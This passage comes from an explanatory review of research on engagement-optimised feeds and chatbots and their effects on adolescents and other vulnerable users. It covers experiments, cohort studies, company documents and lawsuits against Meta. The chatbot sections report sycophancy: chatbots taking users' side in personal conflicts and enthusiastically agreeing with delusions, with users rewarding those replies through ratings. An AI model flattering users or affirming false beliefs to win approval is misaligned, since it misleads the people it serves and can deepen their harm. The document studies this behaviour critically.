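| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

A system trained on clicks would therefore have chosen the target that left people feeling worse off. This is the clearest experimental demonstration that the choice of target matters by itself, since both groups had the same learning method and stock of articles.

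It is less clear which target was better for people. They enjoyed the scandal more, and enjoyment has some value. Someone who has just read about pensions may say she is better off because she thinks she is supposed to feel that way. Khambatta and colleagues didn't check whether anyone went on to save more. The slightly greater willingness to return is also only an intention stated after a single article. Real users might leave a feed full of worthy articles for a rival that offers the scandal.

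Khambatta and colleagues trained the "actual preference" model on what people said they wanted to read, whereas a commercial feed learns from what they do, so this model isn't quite an engagement objective either. A person who says she doesn't want to read about a scandal may still click on a story about it, so a model trained on real clicks could be further from her ideals than this one was.

### What other objectives cost in use

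Companies have less reason to change their objectives if doing so drives users away. In the largest public test, around the 2020 US election, academic researchers worked with Meta to give randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. The result confirms that Meta's ranking caused people to use the apps more. It doesn't show whether they wanted to, because a chronological feed may also be duller.

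Facebook has tested a ranking signal that reflects users' own judgement more closely than engagement does. In November 2020, the *New York Times* reported that the company had surveyed people about whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", then trained a model to predict their answers. When Facebook demoted posts that the model predicted people would call bad, users saw fewer of them but also opened the app less often. The company then adopted a weaker version that didn't reduce how often people opened the app.

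The effect of sending fewer notifications may depend on how long a company measures it. In 2022, Facebook's analysts described an experiment in which they sent some users far fewer notifications. These users visited less at first, but over the following year the loss shrank and became a small gain. A company that ended the test after two weeks would have concluded that more notifications were better. The usual short tests are therefore biased towards features that interrupt people, even when fewer interruptions would eventually improve the company's own measure.

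Researchers can also change a feed without the company's help. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. They compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives. Some alternatives moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up the feed, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. Others added or substituted posts, such as news from reliable sources.

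| Outcome, averaged over the five alternatives | Change |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Reported quality of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Wellbeing | No significant effect |

The changes in use were small, and on X people spent slightly more time. Stray and colleagues conclude that one can't assume every platform has already found the ranking that keeps people on it longest, or that a platform must lose users if it adopts a ranking that is better for society.

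But the new rankings didn't make users happier, and people reported slightly worse experiences. Two of the alternatives accounted for most of that decline: one added news, and the other showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. Both put posts from unfamiliar accounts in people's feeds, which may have displaced posts they valued. Removing an engagement objective isn't enough to serve users well, because the replacement can also be a poor match for what they want.

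The experiment probably provides little evidence about compulsive use, because Stray and colleagues designed the alternatives mainly to reduce political hostility, not to help people stop scrolling. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still had the ordinary feeds on their phones, where most people do most of their scrolling. Many participants also didn't complete the surveys that measured wellbeing. The last one, in January 2025, drew only 3,739 responses, although those who dropped out looked similar to those who stayed.

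### Chatbots

Some randomised trials have found that chatbots help. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, separate from their study of farewells, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. These effects were immediate, and they don't rule out greater isolation in the long term.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) looked for slower effects by having 981 people use a version of ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly varied how it communicated (by text, in a neutral voice or in a more engaging voice) and what people discussed with it (personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked). They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

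The later version of the paper reports no significant effects of these conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent, but loneliness may have led them to use it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the null result means only that changing the voice or the topic made little difference over a month. Fang and colleagues didn't vary what the model's training had rewarded.

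Sycophancy is closer to what training on users' approval would produce. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. When the chatbot took their side, people became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its replies more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

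For example, a man who has quarrelled with his brother asks a chatbot whether he should apologise. If it tells him he has nothing to apologise for, he gives the reply a thumbs-up, comes back to the chatbot later, and doesn't ring his brother. This would count as a success on every measure in an engagement objective. Researchers simulating feedback gaming had to assume that ordinary people reward replies that may be bad for them, and the experiment provides evidence that they do. But it measured only intentions after a brief exchange, and the chatbot's reply is sometimes right, because the brother was in the wrong.

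Evidence on repeated exposure is only starting to appear. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) that links sustained use of sycophantic AI to declining satisfaction with human company. Users also became less likely to prefer advice from people close to them. If these findings hold up, flattery could increase demand for more flattery, because a friend who sometimes disagrees would be less appealing than a chatbot that never does.

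Vecchione and colleagues also report that training a model to be warm makes it more sycophantic, especially when users disclose that they are vulnerable. A developer could therefore get a flattering chatbot without rewarding engagement. To measure how much engagement training adds, a trial would have to give people two versions of a model that differ only in that training.

### Learners rewarded for helping people stop

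Data that a feed could use to detect when someone is least able to resist could also serve that person's own goals, by helping a treatment app decide when to step in. Eken, Solak and colleagues (2026), in *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies*, describe *just-in-time adaptive interventions*, which use data from a phone or watch to offer support when someone needs it. Cravings come and go within hours, so a weekly appointment will usually miss them.

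Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, work out how a learner might do this. They model the person as a planner who discounts the future too heavily. The learner earns a reward when the person reaches a goal, and pays a penalty when the person gives up and a small one each time it interrupts. If the goal is worth G, each step towards it costs c, and every step succeeds, then carrying on from k steps away is worth

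γᵏG − c(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹),

where γ is now the person's own discount factor.

Suppose G is 10, c is 1, and giving up is worth nothing. With γ = 0.4, the goal is worth pursuing from two steps away (0.2) but not from three (−0.92). With γ = 0.9, it is worth 4.58 from three steps away. If a person with γ = 0.4 starts three steps away, the learner therefore needs to make him more patient only once, at the start, for instance by asking him to imagine the future in detail. After one step he will carry on by himself. Someone with a different γ would need help at a different point, so the learner has to adapt to each person.

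Nofshin and colleagues tested their method only on simulated people. Trials with real patients are harder because abstinence is a slow and rare signal. MiWaves, an RL-based app to help young adults reduce their cannabis use, therefore rewarded its algorithm when people opened the app and completed its daily check-ins. Its designers assumed that people who engaged more would use less cannabis. That assumption may be true, but the reward makes even an addiction treatment depend on an engagement objective, so the designers need to verify separately that cannabis use falls.

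### Trials large enough to see vulnerable people

These experiments provide good causal evidence that people use some apps more than they want to, and that a ranking can get more clicks even when people say it serves them worse. They provide much less evidence that learned policies find and exploit the most vulnerable users. Khambatta and colleagues came closest to isolating a learned target, but only for a single article and in a general sample of adults.

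Average results are a poor way to detect such harm. Suppose that 5% of users are vulnerable, and that an engagement-trained feed lowers their wellbeing by half a standard deviation but does not affect anyone else. The average effect is then 0.025 standard deviations. A simple trial with two equal groups would need about 25,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At that 5% rate, Stray and colleagues' trial would have included about 470 vulnerable people, divided among six groups.

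A trial that recruited only vulnerable people would need about 63 in each group to detect the same harm. To avoid the ethical problem of exposing them to something dangerous, researchers could recruit people with an eating disorder or a gambling problem who already use a feed, then remove the engagement target from the ranking for half of them and leave the feed unchanged for the rest. The platform would have to cooperate, but it already runs tests of this kind on far more people every week.

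## Surveys, cohorts and usage records: who is harmed

Cohort studies and companies' usage records cover far more people than most experiments, so they can identify small groups whose problems an average would hide. A cohort study follows the same people for years, which can show whether heavy use came before a problem or after it. But heavy use isn't randomly assigned, and heavy users may differ from other people in ways the researchers didn't measure. These studies also measure use of a whole platform, and rarely separate the effect of the ranking system from the effects of the videos, the friends and the phone.

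### Adolescents and likes

Adolescents may be vulnerable because they are sensitive to approval. On social media, approval often comes as likes, and a platform that decides who sees a post also influences how many likes it gets.

A rat that gets more food for pressing a lever presses it more often, because waiting costs it more. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people post for likes in the same way. Their model balances the effort of posting often against the likes a person misses by posting seldom. In a simple version, the cost of leaving a gap τ between posts is

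C/τ + Rτ,

where C is the effort of posting and R is the average rate of likes. This cost is lowest when τ = √(C/R), so someone who starts getting likes at four times the old rate should halve the gap between posts.

The learning model explained the timing of posts better than a constant posting rate did for about 70% of 2,039 Instagram users. Gaps between posts were about 18%, or about eight hours, shorter when a user's estimated reward was high than when it was low. On three forums about fashion and gardening, the difference was 8% to 18%. A holiday might produce both more likes and more posts, so Lindström and colleagues ran an experiment. They had 176 people post memes for 25 minutes and controlled how many likes each meme received. Gaps between posts were 10.9% longer when likes were scarce.

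A learning algorithm rewarded when users post could therefore increase its reward by showing the posts of a user who is posting less to the friends most likely to approve of them. But responding to likes isn't the same as addiction, as Lindström and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a comedian may perform more often when audiences laugh without being addicted to performing.

Da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Youths’ sensitivity to social media feedback*, fitted the same kind of model to 16,613 Instagram users. Likes changed the timing of posts more among adolescents than among adults in their thirties, with a learning rate 44% higher. People of the same age vary so much that the standardised difference was only 0.08, so a randomly chosen adolescent would be more sensitive than a randomly chosen adult about 52% of the time. Greater sensitivity also means that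 adolescents lose interest sooner when the likes stop.

In an experiment with 92 people aged 16 to 20 and 102 adults, da Silva Pinho and colleagues cut the likes for each meme from about 30 to about 12. The younger group's mood fell by 6.0 points and the adults' by 2.7. Neither group changed how quickly it posted, so no one could have detected the effect on mood from a log of posts.

Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, added habit to the model, defined as a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace regardless of reward. Among 2,696 Twitter users, a mixture of habit and reward learning explained posting best. Younger people and women responded more to rewards, while frequent posters were more habitual. Neither habit nor sensitivity to likes predicted wellbeing. The model may therefore explain why people keep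 posting but not what harms them, and it does not cover people who scroll for hours and never post.

### Hours of use and compulsive use

In 2024, WHO's European office published results from a survey of nearly 280,000 children aged 11, 13 and 15 in 44 countries and regions. The share with problematic social media use had risen from 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2022, when it was 13% among girls and 9% among boys. The survey counted children as problematic users if they reported at least six of nine signs, such as failing to cut down or neglecting other activities. Short-video feeds and the pandemic both spread during those years, and the survey can't separate their effects.

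As with gaming, hours of use alone don't identify the children who have a problem. Many studies have measured only hours, which may be one reason their results conflict.

*Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) used data on 11,876 children from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which has followed American children since they were 9 or 10. The children's average time on social media rose from about 7 to 73 minutes a day over three years. The researchers compared each child with their own usual level. After a year of unusually high use, children tended to have more depressive symptoms the next year, with standardised effects of 0.07 and 0.09 in the two later intervals and no clear effect in the first. Depressive symptoms didn't predict later use.

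Comparing children with themselves over time rules out explanations based on anything about them that stays the same, such as temperament, but not changes that affect both use and mood, such as moving to a school where everyone has a phone and some classmates are unkind. Nagata and colleagues found that children who consistently used social media more weren't consistently more depressed, so comparing only the heaviest and lightest users would have missed the yearly pattern.

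Other cohorts have produced different results. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* covers 1,195 young people in Melbourne. High depressive symptoms a year later were an estimated 6.3 percentage points more common (95% interval 2.7 to 9.9) among those who used social media for more than two hours a day than among those who used it for less than an hour. The estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13. But in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms*, Puukko, Hietajärvi and colleagues (2020) followed 2,891 Finnish adolescents and found that depressive symptoms predicted slightly higher active use later, while active use didn't predict later symptoms. Both results may be right, since the Finnish participants were 13 or older and the study dealt with active use.

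Nagata's team studied compulsive use through ABCD participants' own reports at ages 11 and 12. The children rated statements such as "I've tried to use my social media apps less but I can't" from one (never) to six (very often). According to KIOS's *Research points to how companies could make social media less addictive*, about 16% reported trying and failing to cut down, and 23% reported spending a lot of time thinking about the apps. Two-thirds of the children already had accounts, although most platforms set a minimum age of 13.

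*Prospective Associations Between Early Adolescent Problematic Screen Use, Mental Health, Sleep* (2026) reports on 8,119 of these children a year later. Those with more compulsive use of social media had more depression, attention problems, sleep disturbance and suicidal behaviour, and were more likely to have tried alcohol, tobacco or cannabis. Nagata told NPR that the results for depression, attention and behaviour accounted for the children's initial mental health. Existing problems are therefore less likely to explain those results, though a problem that was only beginning to develop could still have led to the compulsive use.

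### Compulsive use and suicidal behaviour

The best-known study of compulsive use, *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2025), used the same cohort. It sorted 4,285 children by how their answers to questions about addictive use changed over three annual surveys, then compared the groups' risk of suicidal behaviour, which includes preparations as well as attempts.

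| Pattern of addictive social media use | Risk of suicidal behaviour compared with low use | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 2.14 times | 1.61–2.85 |
| High, with a peak | 2.39 times | 1.66–3.43 |

According to Columbia University's *Addictive Use of Social Media, Not Total Time*, about 5% of the children showed suicidal behaviour in the fourth year, and about 40% had high or increasing addictive use of social media. If the children with addictive use had 2.2 times the risk of the others, the rates would be roughly 7.4% and 3.4%. That difference of four children in every 100 is serious, though more than nine in ten of the children with addictive use would have shown no suicidal behaviour.

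Xiao and colleagues found no link between total screen time at the start of the study, when the children were about 10, and later mental health. They measured addictive use over the second, third and fourth years, so the two results aren't directly comparable, though many people have concluded from them that compulsion matters and hours don't. Hours at 14 might have predicted more than hours at 10 did.

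The same timing makes it hard to tell cause from effect. The researchers last surveyed addictive use in the same year they counted suicidal behaviour, so a child who became depressed at 13 could have started using her phone to escape. One of the statements about addictive use was about forgetting one's problems, and children with more problems are more likely to agree with it. Weill Cornell Medicine's *Study Finds Addictive Screen Use, Not Total Screen Time* also cautions that the study doesn't prove addictive use causes mental health problems.

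### Gambling and gaming

A gambling company that optimises for revenue has a direct financial reason to learn from compulsive customers. In 2020, a committee of the British House of Lords reported that 60% of the industry's profits came from the 5% of gamblers who had a gambling problem or were at risk of one. On those figures, the average member of that 5% brings in about 28 times as much profit as the average gambler outside it.

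Suppose an ordinary customer loses £10 a month, an at-risk customer loses £280, and a £5 bonus raises either customer's losses by a tenth. The bonus brings in an extra £1 from the ordinary customer and £28 from the at-risk one. A system that learns to send bonuses only when they bring in more than they cost would send them only to at-risk customers. It could do this using records of past losses, without measuring addiction.

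The exact share of losses that comes from problem gamblers is uncertain because people don't remember their gambling losses accurately. In 2010, Australia's Productivity Commission estimated that problem gamblers supplied about 40% of the money lost on gaming machines, but considered anything from 22% to 60% plausible. A high share doesn't by itself show that an algorithm targeted these customers, because problem gamblers supply much of the revenue from ordinary slot machines, which don't adapt to players' behavior.

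Spending is similarly concentrated in some video games that sell loot boxes, which are packages of virtual items whose contents players see only after paying. Close and colleagues (2021) pooled surveys of players who bought loot boxes and found that the top 5% of spenders supplied about half the revenue. About a third of those big spenders were problem gamblers, and spending rose with gambling problems but not with income. If a game learned to maximise purchases, many of its best customers would be people who have trouble controlling their spending.

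Gaming disorder is uncommon. A review by Stevens and colleagues (2021) estimated its worldwide prevalence at 3.05%, or 1.96% when they used only studies with stricter sampling. People with the disorder may account for a much larger share of revenue when a game earns money each time somebody plays than when it is sold for a single price.

### Depression, attention problems and eating disorders

Many people use feeds to get away from how they feel. Nagata reports in The Washington Post's *New study links ADHD symptoms in boys and addictive social media use* that about 18% of 12-year-olds used social media apps to forget about their problems. *Longitudinal associations between problematic social media use and depressive symptoms* (Raudsepp and Kais, 2019) followed 397 adolescent girls. Those with more depressive symptoms at the start had larger later increases in compulsive use, but compulsive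 use at the start didn't predict later changes in depression.

If low mood makes someone scroll for longer, a system trained to maximize engagement can gain watch time by learning what she watches when she is low, which might be music that cheers her up or videos that keep her miserable. So although low mood leading to longer use is usually an argument against blaming social media, it doesn't rule out harm from an engagement objective. The study by Raudsepp and Kais gives some reason to expect depressed girls to be profitable users, but it doesn't establish whether the feed makes them worse.

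What happens on the platform may matter more than the time spent there. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* reports that growing depressive symptoms in early adolescents were predicted by how badly they felt after comparing themselves with people who seemed better off, rather than by their social media use. In *Negative social media-related experiences and lower general self-efficacy*, the link between hours of use and depressive symptoms weakened when the researchers took bad experiences into account, and online bullying had the strongest link to those symptoms. A ranking system can influence how many enviable strangers a teenager sees, but it has less control over whether a classmate sends cruel messages.

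People with attention disorders may be vulnerable because they have difficulty resisting something new. Ra and colleagues (2018) followed 2,587 American teenagers who had no significant symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder at the start. Two years later, symptoms had appeared in 4.6% of those who did none of 14 digital activities many times a day and 10.5% of those who did all 14 that often. Starting with teenagers who had no significant symptoms is a good safeguard against reverse causation, though some may already have had milder ones. The activities included texting and streaming, so the study doesn't isolate feed use.

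Griffiths and colleagues' study of TikTok feeds is still the best evidence on eating disorders. It found that patients had more difficulty stopping, which a study that measured only hours of use would have missed.

### Attachment to chatbots

Loneliness may make people more open to influence from a chatbot that is always available and rarely disagrees. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to it, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

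Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, took part in a similar study of conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for *disempowerment potential*. This is the risk that the chatbot would distort a user's beliefs, take over value judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), and signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300.

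| Sign | Estimated share | Number at a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.5 million people |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | 700,000 people |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 760,000 conversations |
| Severe vulnerability | About 0.33% of conversations | 3.3 million conversations |

These numbers don't show how many people a chatbot has harmed, because many users were already ill or lonely when they opened it. The number of conversations also isn't the number of people, since one distressed user may hold fifty conversations. The weekly figures could understate the number of people affected over a year if different people appear each week.

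Rare conditions are also hard to count. If an automated judge wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, it would produce about 500 false alarms per million, and Sharma and colleagues flagged only 760 per million for severe distortion. They report that more than 95% of the judge's ratings fell within one level of a person's rating, but this measure would count a "severe" rating as agreeing with a "moderate" one. The count could also be too low, because their initial screening missed about a tenth of the conversations they wanted, and people who act on bad advice may never come back to say so. OpenAI warned that such conversations are difficult to measure and that small changes in method could alter its estimates considerably.

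Sharma and colleagues looked for evidence that something had gone wrong, such as a user expressing regret after sending a message the chatbot had written. They found signs that users had adopted and acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Disempowerment potential rose with the user's vulnerability. This may be partly because vulnerable people often ask about relationships, where about 8% of conversations had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% in software development.

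The most important finding for engagement objectives is that, in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more thumbs-up than average. Chatbots most often distorted beliefs by enthusiastically agreeing with the user, for instance that strangers were following him. Training on such ratings could therefore reward a chatbot for agreeing with a delusion, as happened with Williams and colleagues' simulated users. Sharma and colleagues don't show that Claude learned the behaviour this way. They found that disempowerment potential became more common among rated conversations during 2025, but this may be because different users were leaving ratings.

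In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published an analysis of more than three million ChatGPT conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were rare, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of them. The heaviest users also reported more signs of dependence. Similarly, in Fang and colleagues' experiment, people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier. In both studies, it is unclear whether the heavier use or the problems came first.

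Vecchione and colleagues add accounts of how such dependence starts. They interviewed 18 American adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least weekly, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had begun with practical tasks such as planning or schoolwork before moving on to personal matters without noticing. Several had no insurance or couldn't afford a therapist. One used a chatbot because she didn't want to tire her friends with complaints, but said she wished she had a person to talk to.

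Many of the 18 people knew that the chatbot might be one-sided or make them dependent, and kept using it anyway. Their use therefore shows only that they preferred a chatbot to nothing, not that they preferred it to a therapist or a friend. Taking the chatbot away could therefore leave them worse off. The group was small and chosen because its members already used chatbots in this way, so it can't show how common any of this is.

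### How much is measurement?

Sceptics point out that the average link between social media and mental health is small. *Negative social media-related experiences and lower general self-efficacy* cites a review that found effect sizes from 0.02 to 0.17. If these are correlations, social media use would account for between almost none and about 3% of the differences in people's mental health. *Excessive Screen Time Among U.S. High School Students* adds that "screen time" combines gaming, reading, chatting and videos, which may have opposite effects.

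A small correlation can describe a large difference in risk when the outcome is rare. In the rough calculation from Xiao and colleagues' study, 7.4% of one group and 3.4% of the other showed suicidal behaviour. The correlation between group and behaviour is about 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The small average correlation is therefore a good reason to doubt that social media explains most adolescent depression, but not to dismiss a doubling of risk, if the doubling is real and social media caused it.

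Self-reported use is a more basic problem. A review by Parry and colleagues (2021) found that people's reports of their media use correlated with logged use at only 0.38. If the errors are random, a true correlation of 0.10 between logged use and depression would shrink to about 0.04 when use is self-reported. But the errors may not be random, since an unhappy teenager may overestimate her hours and also describe them as out of control. Nagata and colleagues' study of hours partly avoids this by having children report their use and parents report the symptoms. Studies of compulsive use can't avoid self-report so easily, because a log doesn't record that someone was trying to stop.

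Questionnaires can also classify enthusiasm as addiction. WBHM's *Screen addiction and suicidal behaviors are linked for teens, a study shows* reports that 47.5% of 11- and 12-year-olds agreed that they lost track of how much they used their phones, but someone absorbed in a novel could also lose track of how long they had been reading. In Xiao and colleagues' study, about half the children had "high" addictive use of phones. "High" describes a group found by a statistical model and doesn't mean that half of all children have a disorder. Satchell and colleagues (2021) rewrote a social media addiction questionnaire to ask about spending time with friends in person, and 69% of their participants met its criteria for addiction.

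Adults may also be too quick to call themselves addicted. In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), Anderson and Wood surveyed American Instagram users. About 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2% had enough symptoms to be at risk of addiction. In a second study, prompting people to think of their use as an addiction made them feel less in control and blame themselves more. Anderson and Wood argue that most of these users have a habit, and that calling it an addiction makes it harder to change.

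Their results are a strong reason not to count everyone who says "I'm addicted to my phone" as addicted. They are consistent with Allcott and colleagues' finding that many adults will limit their own use when given the chance, because someone can have an unwanted habit without an addiction. The results come from adults on Instagram and may not apply to 12-year-olds. Even if only 2% of users were addicted, that would be 20 million people on a platform with a billion users.

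The sceptics' argument about averages is weakest where researchers have followed individuals closely. Valkenburg and colleagues (2021) surveyed 387 Dutch adolescents several times a day for three weeks and estimated the effect of social media on each one's self-esteem. The effect was tiny or absent for 88%, positive for 4% and negative for 8%. Even the negative effects were modest and lasted hours, so they may not add up to an illness. But an average close to zero does not make the effect on the 8% any smaller, and a feed that learns from watch time has no data on which group an adolescent is in.

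## Case reports, company documents and legal findings

A platform can survey teenagers about feelings that its viewing logs don't record. Meta did so during the 2023–24 school year, in an internal study that Reuters reported in October 2025. Its researchers asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then looked at what the app had shown them over three months. Content the researchers called "eating disorder adjacent", such as posts that judge people's body types, made up 10.5% of what the app showed the 223 teenagers who often felt bad and 3.3% of what it showed the others.

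The unhappy teenagers also saw about twice as much material that Meta classes as mature, risky, cruel or distressing. The researchers cautioned that they couldn't tell whether the posts or the unhappiness came first, since a girl who dislikes her body may go looking for such posts. Griffiths and colleagues had the same problem with their TikTok records. But Meta controls the ranking, so it could have tested this by changing the ranking for half of the teenagers and checking whether the gap closed. Its existing filters, designed to detect posts that break its rules, missed 98.5% of the sensitive ones.

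Engadget's *Instagram tests new limits* reports that in 2026 Meta began testing limits meant to keep Instagram from recommending post after post to teenagers on subjects such as nutrition, weightlifting or coping with anxiety. One such post may be harmless or even useful, so a filter that checks posts one at a time would let them all through.

### Compulsive use in the companies' own research

Lawsuits have made much more of this research public. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes several Meta presentations. In one from May 2020, researchers told colleagues that emotion, novelty and reward mainly drive teenagers' decisions, and that this makes them "very vulnerable" while the part of the brain that sets limits is immature. They described likes, comments and notifications as rewards that keep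 teenagers coming back. A diagram in the same presentation showed fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions leading to less time spent.

In August 2022, Meta's researchers also reported that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used the app late at night, at times that probably reduced their sleep. Neither figure is a rate of addiction. The second suggests that a company can detect one sign of trouble from the time of day alone, and could therefore train a ranking system to stop counting late-night use as a success.

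The document most relevant to learned ranking is from June 2023. In it, Meta's researchers wrote that teenagers had worse experiences than adults on measures of safety, and that engagement terms especially drove the ranking of what teenagers saw. This is evidence that an engagement objective had more influence on the feeds of a vulnerable group, but not that anyone chose the objective because the group was vulnerable.

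Reuters' *Meta users survey found 19% of young teens on Instagram report seeing* describes a January 2021 memo in which a Meta researcher recommended focusing on teenagers because they influence which apps their families use. The memo suggests a motive for keeping teenagers, but companies of all kinds want young customers, so it adds little unless Meta also knew that its product harmed them.

The plaintiffs cite a 2020 Meta project called Mercury. According to a November 2025 court filing, Meta found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and it then ended the project. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed, and participants' expectations can distort such trials. But later, larger trials found small effects in the same direction.

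TikTok's documents became public partly by accident in October 2024, when faulty redactions in a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky allowed Kentucky Public Radio to read passages that the court had sealed. TikTok's researchers had linked compulsive use to anxiety, poorer memory and less empathy, and noted that it interfered with sleep and school. They had also worked out that users form a habit after about 260 videos, which takes about 35 minutes at eight seconds per video. Kentucky's lawyers concluded that an average user is then likely to become addicted, but no clinical definition of addiction would support that conclusion.

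TikTok also tested a tool that prompts teenagers after an hour's use in a day. It reduced their average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107. The company judged the tool partly by whether press coverage improved public trust, and a project manager wrote that the aim wasn't to reduce time spent. TikTok replied that the complaint relied on misleading quotations and outdated documents.

These papers are good evidence of what the companies knew, because the people who wrote them had access to the data and no reason to help a future plaintiff. They are weaker evidence of the products' effects. Lawyers picked the excerpts from a huge number of pages, and an employee's joke about pushing drugs, which also appears in the filings, is much less informative than a survey of 1,149 people. Publicity of this kind may also discourage companies from studying harm, since a company that never does so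 will have no embarrassing study to disclose.

### Recommending children to predators

In one example of exploitation from the New Mexico documents, the victim isn't the user whose engagement earns the reward. In a June 2019 test, Meta staff found that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" (adults who approach children for sex) were teenagers. In a 2020 internal chat, an employee attributed 80% of improper connections between adults and minors to the feature that suggests people a user may know.

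Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company's product is very good at connecting people with whatever interests them, including when that interest is little girls. Nobody needs to have programmed it to do this. A system that learns from who follows whom will treat this interest like any other unless someone adds a rule against it. The harm here comes from the learned recommendations, and the wording of the interface hardly matters.

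### K.G.M. v. Meta and Google

Thousands of families have sued social media companies, and the courts try a few *bellwether* cases first to indicate how the rest might go. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70%, and another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

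K.G.M. said she became addicted as a child and that this worsened her depression, anxiety and distress about her body. According to Legal Reader's *Meta Appeals Verdict in Landmark Social Media Addiction Lawsuit*, she testified that she had once used Instagram for more than 16 hours in a day and that she feared missing something whenever she was off it. Her testimony clearly describes compulsive use but doesn't by itself identify the cause.

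The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains that the plaintiff's lawyers concentrated on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and the companies objected repeatedly when the argument approached content. The public accounts don't make clear whether the jury also blamed the learned ranking, and a finding of negligent design doesn't reveal which part of the design persuaded the jurors. The verdict is therefore better evidence about the interface than about engagement objectives.

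The standard of proof also limits what the verdict establishes. A California civil jury decides whether a claim is more likely true than not, and only nine of the 12 jurors need to agree. Punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of the company's malice, oppression or fraud, but that higher standard does not apply to whether the app made the plaintiff ill. The jury also considered only K.G.M., so its verdict is compatible with Instagram having harmed millions of others or very few.

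A run of verdicts would show how juries respond to selected cases, but not how often feeds cause harm, because the plaintiffs are not a random sample of users. Lawyers look for clients with severe injuries and good records, and both sides argue about which cases should go first. A defendant can settle a case it expects to lose. If a plaintiff drops a case, as happened in July 2026, there is no finding.

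Both companies asked for a new trial or for judgment in their favour despite the verdict, as MyNewsLA's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026) reported. The trial judge refused in early June. Meta filed its appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too.

### New Mexico v. Meta

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million for 75,000 consumer protection violations, at $5,000 each. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 who had used the platforms because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The 75,000 is therefore a count of young people deceived, although people often cite it as a finding that Meta harmed that many children.

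Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second phase without a jury, on whether Meta had created a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone. Courts have mostly applied the idea to things like smoke and blocked roads. Meta's lawyers suggested the comparison with a polluting factory, to argue that a court may stop the pollution but not close the factory. The judge adopted the comparison, ruling on 6 August 2026 that the platforms were the factory, the posts and advertisements its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children its pollution.

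He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment. The state had proposed a 15-year programme, which he cut to five years, and he reduced the sum again because other companies share the blame. His other orders apply to accounts of people under 18 in New Mexico:

| Feature | What the court ordered |
|---|---|
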